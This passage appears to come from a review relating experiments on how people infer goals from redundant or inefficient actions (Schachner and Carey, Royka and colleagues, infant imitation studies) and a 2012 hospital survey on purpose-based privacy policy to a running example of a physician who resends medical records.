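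The third experiment comes closest to deleting an action from a plan. Tim held a star and jumped towards a box marked with a star, but stopped before reaching it. Some participants saw only this. Others saw him jump away again, and others saw him go back and forth more times. With 30 participants analysed in each group, the answers were:

| What Tim did | Final position | Movement was the goal | Outside goal |
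|---|---|---|---|
| jumped towards the box | nearer the box | 0 | 28 |
| towards, away | where he started | 10 | 12 |
| towards, away, towards | nearer the box | 12 | 15 |
| towards, away, towards, away | where he started | 13 | 16 |

In the third row, Tim ends up exactly where he does in the first, so he could have left out the last two sets of jumps. When they were added, the number of people who saw the movement as the goal rose from 0 to 12. Whether Tim returned to his starting point made little difference, so the lack of lasting change did not prompt this answer.

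More repetition also made little difference once Tim had moved away from the box. That fits the idea that observers think Tim settled on a pattern and kept to it, rather than choosing each jump separately. But an experiment with 30 people per group could miss a moderate increase, and counting people's answers does not measure how confident they were.

Schachner and Carey explain why people usually attribute a movement to a goal beyond the movement itself when one fits. Any movement can be explained by the goal of making that movement, but there are so many such goals that each must start with a low probability. Observers should therefore infer one only when the movement is clearly intentional and serves no likely outside goal.

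This fallback takes effect slowly because the physician's sendings are costless. Suppose an observer gives treatment a prior probability of 90% and divides the other 10% equally among 1,000 patterns that the physician might enjoy for their own sake, one of which is sending every time. Suppose also that a physician who cares only about treatment would choose at random among the four actions in s6. The odds still favour treatment over that pattern by about 9 to 1 after five sendings, but they favour the pattern by about 117 to 1 after ten.

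### Reading needless movement as a message

People may also decide that an odd movement is a signal. In *People infer communicative action through an expectation for efficient communication*, Royka, Chen and colleagues (2022) propose that observers look for movements that quickly show they are not meant to change the physical world. Such movements are rare in ordinary activity. On their account, inefficiency alone is not enough, because someone who zigzags towards a door wastes effort but is still clearly heading for the door.

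In a first study and its replication, 60 adults in total watched a point travel along 23 paths. The experimenters told them that the point was a person walking and asked whether the person was trying to communicate with someone watching from above. The further a path departed from the shortest route, the more communicative the participants judged it, with correlations of 0.80 and 0.87. Repeating a path also raised the ratings.

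When the experimenters added borders that could explain the detours, the average rating fell from 4.64 to 2.99 out of 7, and from 4.92 to 3.06 in a replication. The participants were therefore not reacting only to complicated shapes.

Later studies used videos of a woman making a hand movement, such as wiping her hands or moving her hair, once or three times. When US participants were asked which of two videos showed communication, they chose the repeated movement over the single one in 91% of trials. Residents of San Borja, a town in Bolivia, did so in 76% of trials, and the Tsimane', who farm and forage in the Bolivian Amazon, in 61% to 63%. All the figures were above chance, but Royka and colleagues warn that the groups may have understood the task differently.

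A forced choice cannot show whether people would think of communication unprompted, so in another study participants judged whether the woman was alone. This time she repeated a movement in a place where it could not serve its usual purpose. In 95% of trials, US participants inferred that someone else was in the room, and Tsimane' participants did so in 79%. When she made an ordinary movement once, both groups mostly answered that she was alone.

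Royka and colleagues connect their findings to those on Tim. When observers have no reason to think anyone is there to receive a message, they fall back on explaining the movement as its own goal. When someone else is present, they again interpret it as communication. An earlier study, *Movement as a message*, similarly treats repetition as an unambiguous sign that the movement is the goal, and proposes that people use such signs to recognise gestures. A colleague who saw the physician resend a record might therefore think he was trying to get the practice's attention. That explanation would be less likely if nobody at the practice could see the copies arrive.

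Context can also hide a message. Royka and colleagues give the example of someone who scratches an eye with the middle finger and can then deny having made an offensive gesture. The physician who refers a patient to his own practice for a test the patient needs has the same deniability. A signal also doesn't have to include anything unnecessary. *Guiding Inference* proposes that people often reveal their intentions through efficient action alone. *Expectation violations signal goals in novel human communication*, published in 2025, examines the more unusual cases, in which messages depart from what the receiver expects.

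### Copying unnecessary steps

Children sometimes copy an action when a simpler one would do. Csibra describes an experiment in which 14-month-olds watched an adult lean forward and switch on a light with her head. Most infants copied this if her hands had been free, but only a minority did if she had been holding a blanket around her shoulders. The infants seem to have understood that she used her head because her hands were full, a reason that did not apply to them because their own hands were free.

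When the adult's hands were free, her choice to use her head needed another explanation. The child may have thought that using the head mattered for its own sake, or that it affected the light in a way a hand would not, but copying alone does not show which.

In a 2011 study by Legare and Whitehouse, children copied an adult more exactly when her movements left everything as it had been, for example when she moved an object and put it back. Legare and Whitehouse suggest that the lack of effect prompts children to treat the action as a ritual. Schachner and Carey argue instead that the children may have concluded that the movements were the goal and copied that goal as they would any other.

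People also have a social reason to copy unnecessary actions. *Infants are sensitive to the social signaling value of shared inefficient behaviors* argues that an inefficient action attracts attention and looks intentional, so someone who repeats it appears to be imitating on purpose. For example, a new physician might resend finished records because the senior physicians do. This would do nothing for the patient, but it would help the physician fit in, so an observer should count it as serving a social purpose.

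### Mistakes and habits

These experiments provide less evidence about mistakes and habits, partly because Schachner and Carey wanted to study intentional actions. In their third experiment, they excluded the four of 154 participants who said that Tim had moved by accident. Some of the remaining participants still described a change of mind. One suggested that Tim wanted to put the star in the box but became scared and backed away. On that account, he had an ordinary goal, and his indecision explained the extra jumps.

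Royka and colleagues allow for error in their definition of rarity. People pursuing ordinary goals often take a wrong turn or walk oddly, so such inefficiencies should not count as signals.

Recognising a habit may require comparing an action with the person's own past behaviour. In *Beyond rationality*, Ongchoco and Jara-Ettinger hypothesise that people judge efficiency relative to a baseline for each agent, because emotions and personal quirks affect how everyone moves. Suppose two physicians each resend a celebrity's finished record. If one resends every patient's record and the other has never resent one before, the first probably has a habit and the second is more suspicious. A model that looks only at the celebrity's record treats them identically. Comparing across patients would not completely clear the habitual sender, though, since he might be profiting from all the records.

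### Effort and costless redundancy

None of these experiments reproduces the physician's situation, in which the action neither costs nor delays anything that the model counts. They differ in how close they come:

| Case | Unnecessary action | What it costs | When it happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infants and the ball | jumping over nothing | effort and delay | before the goal |
| Tim and the star | jumping away and back | effort and delay | before the star reaches the box |
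| Walking paths | detours and retraced steps | effort and delay | no stated goal |
| Repeated hand movements | moving the hair again | very little effort | perhaps after the first movement has worked |
| The physician in s6 | resending the record | nothing | after the last reward |

The repeated hand movements are the closest match to redundant but costless actions. If the first movement put the woman's hair in place, the other two were trailing actions that took almost no effort, and most US participants still saw meaning in them. But viewers might have thought the first attempt failed, and the forced-choice question did not offer fidgeting as an answer.

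In *Young Children's Understanding of Helping as Increasing Another Agent's Utility* (2025), a character could open either of two doors with the same effort, but one of them gave another character a shorter path. This tests whether infants notice the difference in benefit. Testing the physician's tie would require two options with equal effort and equal benefit, one of which is to do nothing.

### The hospital survey

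In 2012 Tschantz and colleagues ran a survey to test whether most people share their view that an action's purpose depends on the plan behind it, not on whether the action helped. In each of four scenarios, a hospital's policy allowed employees to share a patient's medical record with an outside specialist only to treat the patient. A case worker shared a record solely to treat the patient or solely to cut the hospital's costs, and the specialist's treatment either succeeded or failed.

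They received 207 completed questionnaires from people recruited online and excluded 20 respondents who had answered at least two factual questions about the scenarios incorrectly. The remaining 187 each judged all four scenarios in random order:

| Aim | Treatment | Policy obeyed | Policy not obeyed |
|---|---|---|---|
| treat the patient | succeeded | 97% | 2% |
| treat the patient | failed | 95% | 4% |
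| cut costs | succeeded | 24% | 71% |
| cut costs | failed | 17% | 79% |

The rest said they did not know. The plan affected answers far more than the result did. When the aim was to cut costs, success slightly increased the share who thought the case worker had obeyed the policy, a statistically significant difference. Respondents gave similar answers when asked directly whether the sharing was for treatment, but success then made no significant difference.

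Some respondents who excused the cost-cutting case worker wrote that someone trying to treat the patient would have done the same thing. An auditor who can see only the actions applies this standard. In a pilot study of ten people, one respondent doubted the stated aim because sending records to specialists would not by itself reduce costs. This respondent rejected a purpose that the action would not serve, which is the same reasoning as in the experiments on movement.

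Tschantz and colleagues acknowledge that mentioning plans in the scenarios may have encouraged people to think about them. An observer in a real hospital would seldom learn the case worker's aim so directly.

The survey tests whether people judge what an action is for by the agent's plan or by its success, but it does not test redundant actions. In every scenario, the case worker shares the record once, before the specialist attempts any treatment. The answers support the view that a failed referral can still be for treatment, but they do not show whether people think endless resending is for treatment too. Testing that would require a scenario in which a case worker who planned only to treat the patient shares the record again after the patient has recovered.
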